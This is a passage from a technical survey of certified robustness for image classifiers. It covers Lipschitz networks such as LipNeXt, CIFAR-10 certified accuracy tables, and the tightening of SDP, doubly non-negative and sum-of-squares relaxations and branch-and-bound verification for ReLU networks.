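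The guarantee covers ℓ∞ perturbations of the wave coefficients, not of the pixels, so it cannot be compared with the usual ℓ∞ results. Awasthi and colleagues defend the choice by showing that a large change in a single coefficient is visible even when the pixels change little. The method loses accuracy on data where the discarded directions contain information about the class.

Projection helps with ℓ2 certificates as well, because a classifier that ignores most directions can tolerate stronger noise in the rest. For CIFAR-10, at a certified accuracy of 35% for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, accuracy on unperturbed images was about 65% with projection and about 50% with the earlier smoothing method.

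### Current certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The highest deterministic results for ℓ2 now come from Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the certificate. If the list of class scores changes by at most L times the ℓ2 change in the input, the answer is safe within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

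This requires a single run of the network. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Designers therefore make the weight matrices orthogonal, which preserves the length of their input. Each layer then has norm 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. Many earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights, which added a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the matrices directly, with steps that almost exactly preserve orthogonality, and corrects the small errors after each pass through the training data. This reduced computation enough to train networks with more than a billion parameters.

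The table gives leading results from the 2026 comparisons by Melis et al. and Hu et al. It leaves out randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are probabilistic.

| Region | Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | ReLU, attack and interval loss | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ReLU, attack and interval loss | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
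| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The ℓ2 figures are higher, but the radii are not comparable, because the ℓ2 ball neither contains nor fits inside either ℓ∞ box. The ball, with radius 36/255 (about 0.14), allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the boxes of half-width 2/255 and 8/255 both forbid. But if all 3,072 values change equally, the ball allows only 0.65/255 each. The corners of the two boxes therefore lie about three and twelve times as far from the image as the ball's surface, respectively.

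Converting one kind of certificate into the other gives a fairer comparison. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains an ℓ∞ box of half-width 1.95/255, so LipNeXt certifies at least 55.8% of images at almost the usual ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. That is about as many as pure interval training certifies, but still 9 points below the best network trained for ℓ∞, even though LipNeXt had extra training data and far more parameters. Conversely, an ℓ∞ box of half-width 8/255 contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only 8/255, so the ℓ∞ networks' certificates fall well short of an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

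Looseness in the final certificate explains little of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack leaves the ReLU network with 36.7% accuracy, so better verification could add less than one point. Adversarial training reaches 42.0% under the same attack, so certified training loses about 5 points of robust accuracy. The rest of the difficulty exists even without a certificate, because a larger region leaves more room for successful attacks.

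### Which certificate suits which norm

Under ℓ2 perturbations, Lipschitz networks have removed much of the accuracy loss that De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured. At radius 36/255, their COAP network had 55% robust accuracy and their adversarially trained network had 70%. LipNeXt reaches 73% certified accuracy without extra data. The comparison is not controlled, because LipNeXt is much larger, but it shows that the large losses under ℓ2 did not come from the norm alone.

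The same design does not carry over to ℓ∞, because the only matrices that preserve every vector's ℓ∞ norm are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. A layer built from them would have almost nothing to learn. SortNet instead uses neurons whose output never changes by more than the ℓ∞ change in their input. Its 4.6-point lead over the best ReLU network at 8/255 suggests that designing the network for the norm helps in ℓ∞ too.

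*Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, draws a related distinction between smoothing, which measures robustness equally in all directions, and interval methods, which do not. Each approach is still exact for some functions in the norm that suits it less. Enclosing the box in a ball loses nothing for a sum of coordinates, because the worst input is a corner that both regions share, and the same is true of enclosing the ball in a box when the function is a single coordinate. The loss depends on how the network combines its inputs, so training with a certificate can reduce it.

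The SDP does not fit neatly into either group. The proof of its scaling theorem encloses the box in a ball, and for the random matrix and the hand-made classifier, the SDP's bound on the box was at best slightly better than on that ball. But the relaxation also constrains each coordinate separately, and for the projections of Awasthi and colleagues these constraints matter a great deal. The maximum of xᵀΠx on the ball around the box is 3,072. The SDP bound on the box is less than a third of that, about 913, because the subspace is concentrated on relatively few coordinates.

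## Does tightening the relaxation close the gap on the box?

If a loose SDP causes the losses on the ℓ∞ box, a tighter one should recover certified accuracy there. Researchers tighten the SDP by adding constraints that every real input satisfies, which remove only fake solutions. They have tried several kinds of constraints, almost always on networks that were already trained.

### Layer bounds

A layer bound for a neuron z with limits l and u comes from the inequality (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0. In the vector picture, this inequality confines the neuron's vector within a sphere of radius (u − l)/2 centred on the line of e. A narrower range therefore limits how far the vector can deviate from that line.

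Raghunathan and colleagues applied this constraint to the inputs and to every hidden layer except the last, with limits from interval arithmetic. For their two MNIST networks with a single hidden layer, the SDP therefore used only the bounds from the input box, and it certified 80% of images. Leaving out the intermediate layer bounds cut the certified share from 82% to below 10% on one network, which must be their third, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons.

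Layer bounds also helped in Chiu and Zhang's box tests, which used networks with two hidden layers. Depending on the network, adding layer bounds let the SDP certify between 45% and 71% of the images that it had previously failed to certify and the attack had failed to break.

These limits take little computation because they come from a looser method. Chiu and colleagues point out that SDPs are too slow to compute the limits for every neuron, although tight limits are critical in deep networks.

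### Leaving out the basic constraints

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues loosened the SDP instead. Their version, SDP-cert-loose, keeps the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 but drops the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y. For one image of an eight, the full SDP ruled out all nine wrong digits. The loose version could not rule out a two, because the bound for that digit rose above zero, from −0.18 to 0.04.

They also ran a larger test on a network with one hidden layer, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They report that the SDP certified 42% of images with neither of the two inequalities, 88% with z ≥ 0 restored, and 88% with both. The average time per image rose from 104 to 152 to 329 minutes.

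These percentages cannot come from the constraints that the paper lists. Without z ≥ y, an SDP solution can set every hidden neuron to zero for any input, which leaves each class's score equal to its output bias. The certified bound can then be negative for every wrong class only if the right class has the largest bias, so the SDP could certify images of at most one of the ten digits. The inequality z ≥ y is therefore essential, although it looks unnecessary from the reported percentages. Either the solver used other constraints or the percentages are wrong.

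### Products that cannot be negative

The ordinary SDP allows an entry of P to be negative even when it represents a product of two non-negative numbers. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, rewrite the problem so that every variable is non-negative. They describe a neuron with input y by its output z and by w = z − y, which equals −y when y is negative and 0 otherwise. The ReLU conditions become z ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and zw = 0. They also add a variable for the distance to each side of the box, such as ε − xᵢ.

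The doubly non-negative relaxation requires the matrix of all these products to be positive semidefinite and to have no negative entries. For neuron j and one side of the box, for example, it requires

P[zⱼ(ε − xᵢ)] = εP[zⱼ] − P[xᵢzⱼ] ≥ 0.

The matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices vvᵀ. The condition P[zw] = 0 applies only to the sum, so in a fake solution one v can contribute a positive product and another a negative one, and the two cancel. If every v had only non-negative entries, nothing could cancel, and each v would describe a real input and its activations. Brown and colleagues prove that the problem with this stronger requirement is exact, but checking whether a matrix has such a decomposition is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only the entries of the sum to be non-negative, which guarantees such a decomposition only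 for matrices with up to four rows.

For the hand-made box classifier, this relaxation closes the gap completely, as layer bounds did. Take the neuron a = ReLU(x − 1) with x between −1 and 1. Its ReLU equation can be written as

P[a²] + P[a(1 − x)] = 0.

The first term is a squared length, and the new inequality makes the second nonnegative. Both must be zero, so a = 0. The same holds for every other neuron, which gives a certified bound of exactly 0 on the unit box in every dimension. So a perfect classifier for the box dataset passes this test, whereas the SDP used in the 2024 training experiment rejects every such classifier.

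The tightened relaxation is not exact for every function on a box. For the three-coordinate quadratic from the theory section, the true maximum is 2, but the ordinary SDP gives 3. It reaches 3 with a fake solution in which every coordinate has the value 0 and every pair has the product −½. This solution also satisfies the new inequalities (for example, P[(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)] = ½ ≥ 0), so the bound remains 3.

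In *(DNN)²* (August 2026), Zhang, Papalia and colleagues tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on networks with random weights, using 100 networks for each of several widths and depths, and compared its bounds with the true worst case, computed by an exact method. The ordinary SDP grew looser as the networks became wider or deeper, but the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. This is the best evidence that a tighter relaxation can close the gap on a box. But every network had only two inputs, so the tests do not show how the gap changes with the input dimension. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

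### Product constraints on image networks

On image networks, researchers have so far added only some of these products. Boyer and colleagues multiply pairs of known inequalities to get constraints they call RLT cuts, after the reformulation-linearization technique. For two neurons with upper limits u₁ and u₂, one such cut is (u₁ − z₁)(u₂ − z₂) ≥ 0. Their SDPs also include the upper line from the linear bounds, which for a single neuron is tighter than the SDP.

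They tested three versions on 100 MNIST images and two deep networks, at ℓ∞ radii of 0.026 and 0.015. The counts are out of 96 and 100 correctly classified images.

| SDP | 100 neurons per layer: certified | Seconds per image | 200 neurons per layer: certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer bounds and upper lines | 41 | 559 | 56 | 906 |
| The same with 10% of the RLT cuts | 41 | 3,699 | 56 | 12,184 |
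| One SDP for all wrong classes, with 60% to 100% of the cuts | 25 | 5,896 | 71 | 5,054 |

Adding a tenth of the cuts took 7 to 13 times as long and certified no more images. The last version certified 15 more on the wider network but 16 fewer on the narrower one. Unlike the others, it handles all nine wrong digits at once and removes neurons that are always on, which shrinks the matrix but loosens some constraints. We therefore cannot credit the gain on the wider network to the cuts alone. Boyer and colleagues do not report how many images withstood an attack, so we cannot tell how much of the gap remained.

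### Sum-of-squares relaxations

A sum-of-squares relaxation proves f ≤ t by writing t − f as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. Each term is a square, or a square times a quantity that the constraints keep non-negative. At order k, the terms have degree at most 2k, and the ordinary SDP corresponds to order 1. On a bounded region such as a box, the bounds approach the true worst case as the order rises.

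The quadratic function with three coordinates shows what order 2 adds. The function q = −2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) is linear in each coordinate separately, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner, where every xᵢ² is 1. Let p = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. At every corner, p² = 4p, and so

2 − q = 2p = ½p².

This proves that q never exceeds 2, its true maximum. The proof needs the square of p, which contains products of four coordinates. Order 1 does not include such products.

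For a ReLU network, order 2 can derive layer bounds without outside help. Let z = ReLU(y) be a neuron in the first hidden layer, and suppose the box constraints imply y ≤ u for some positive u. Since z² = zy,

u · z(u − z) = z(u − z)² + z²(u − y).

Neither term on the right can be negative. Hence z² ≤ uz, which is the layer bound with limits 0 and u.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (July 2026) states conditions under which a version of order 2 is exact. The input region is a box, and the network has one hidden layer. The other conditions concern the neurons that can switch between on and off inside the box:

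- Each one shares input coordinates with at most one other.
- If two of them share coordinates, those coordinates enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Whatever value that sum takes, each neuron's private inputs can still turn it on or off.
- The always-on neurons affect the output only through weighted sums that the switching neurons already use.

A fully connected layer fails these conditions if two or more of its neurons can switch, because none of them has any private inputs. So the theorem doesn't cover the networks in the 2024 training experiment or the fully connected MNIST networks.

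One step of the proof also needs repair. The paper uses Azuma and colleagues' result that the ordinary SDP is exact for one neuron, but omits their condition that the neuron be on at the centre of the interval. For ReLU(x − 0.7) with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 0.3, but the ordinary SDP gives 0.357. Order 2 gives 0.3 because it includes the layer bound derived above. The theorem may still be correct, but its proof cannot assume that the ordinary SDP is exact for every one-neuron case.

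Higher orders soon become too large to solve. The table compares the number of matrix rows for two box networks of the 2024 design, which have two hidden layers of 3d neurons, and an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Brown and colleagues' formulation uses four variables per input and two per neuron.

| Relaxation | d = 5 | d = 40 | MNIST, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SDP | 36 | 281 | 1,285 |
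| Doubly non-negative | 81 | 641 | 4,137 |
| Sum of squares, order 2, all products | 666 | 39,621 | 826,255 |

Smaller blocks for neurons that share inputs can reduce the last row a great deal, but not when every neuron uses every input.

### Splitting the region or the neurons

Instead of adding constraints, a verifier can split the box into smaller boxes, which narrows the neurons' ranges and tightens every relaxation. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension, as the hand-made classifier shows. Suppose the verifier uses the SDP without layer bounds, and the threshold is just under 0.3. If a piece contains two corners of the unit box, at least one coordinate still runs from −1 to 1 there. That coordinate alone contributes 0.414 to the certified bound, which exceeds the threshold. Each piece can therefore contain at most one corner, so the verifier needs at least 2ᵈ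 pieces, or about a trillion at d = 40.

Most current verifiers split neurons instead, using a method called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes the steps. The verifier first computes limits for all neurons. If the resulting bound does not settle the question, it picks a neuron that can switch and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off, so that the neuron is linear in each. The verifier then recomputes the limits, discards any subproblem they settle, and splits the rest again.

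With n switching neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ final cases. The 30 hidden neurons of a box network at d = 5 allow about a billion, and the 240 neurons at d = 40 allow about 10⁷². A good relaxation lets the verifier discard most cases early. But as the radius grows, more neurons can switch and the linear bounds on each become looser, so the verifier has more cases and can discard fewer of them. This is why Chiu and colleagues find that branch and bound works best at small radii.

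Shmuel and Katz reduce the splitting by adding inequalities that involve several neurons at once. In the earlier example with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a suitable inequality is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, whereas bounding each neuron with its own line gives only z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3. Finding such inequalities for all neurons takes too long, so they choose a small subset of neurons, using the rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split. In their tests on MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems with these inequalities and took 17% less time.

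Boyer and colleagues suggest combining branch and bound with their SDP. Each split fixes another neuron, so the matrix would shrink as the search goes deeper.

### What SDP solvers could handle in 2026

Solvers have become faster, but the networks they can handle remain small. Boyer and colleagues' single SDP for all wrong classes helps most when there are many classes. On a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it took 35 minutes per image, while separate SDPs for each class took 20 hours on the one image they tried. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. The single SDP certified 121 of those 139, but at an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step.

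A standard solver ran out of memory on the doubly non-negative relaxation for a test network with 11 inputs and 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing the full matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. In their tests, running time grew roughly in proportion to network size, and the method found the relaxation's true optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape.

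In the other cases the solver may have stopped at a suboptimal point, where the value is not a valid bound. A certificate therefore needs a proof that the solver has reached the optimum. For the ordinary SDP, the solver's multipliers usually provide one. With the added inequalities, many sets of multipliers fit the same solution, and only some prove that it is optimal. Zhang and colleagues search for a suitable set by solving another SDP of the original size, so computing the certificate doesn't yet scale as well as computing the solution.

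In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues still considered full SDPs computationally prohibitive above 10,000 neurons. Their method replaces the full semidefinite condition on the matrix with a stricter one that compares each diagonal entry, after rescaling, with the other entries in its row. It certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than earlier methods on five networks. The method also has an ℓ∞ version, but these gains are all for ℓ2 perturbations, so they don't show that it would narrow the gap on the box.

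### From checking networks to training them

The failed box runs need a tighter certificate during training, because the SDP they used cannot certify any accurate network. A better verifier applied after training can only reveal robustness that the network already has. Raghunathan and colleagues, Boyer and colleagues, and Shmuel and Katz tested their methods as verifiers, and Zhang and colleagues used networks with random weights. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues note that most leading verifiers are not used in training, and they leave building advanced ones into the training objective to future work. Training with certificates has mostly relied on interval and linear bounds, or on simpler SDPs.

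The doubly non-negative relaxation is small enough to use in training the box networks, though nobody appears to have tried it. At d = 5, its matrix has 81 rows instead of 36, so each round of the 2024 training algorithm would take about 11 times as much computation, plus the work for some 3,300 inequalities. Each inequality adds one multiplier to the dual, and any non-negative value of that multiplier gives a valid bound, so the algorithm could train these multipliers along with the rest. If accuracy at d = 5 rose well above 69%, the most that the original SDP permits, this would confirm that the missing constraints had held it down. If accuracy stayed near 62%, the obstacle would more likely be the optimisation.

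An SDP of any fixed order takes polynomial time, so unless P = NP it cannot be exact for every ReLU network. Training could still succeed despite the hardness results, because it does not have to produce one of the hard networks. The hand-made box classifier shows that a network can be both accurate and easy to certify, but it is not known whether gradient descent can find such networks for large boxes.
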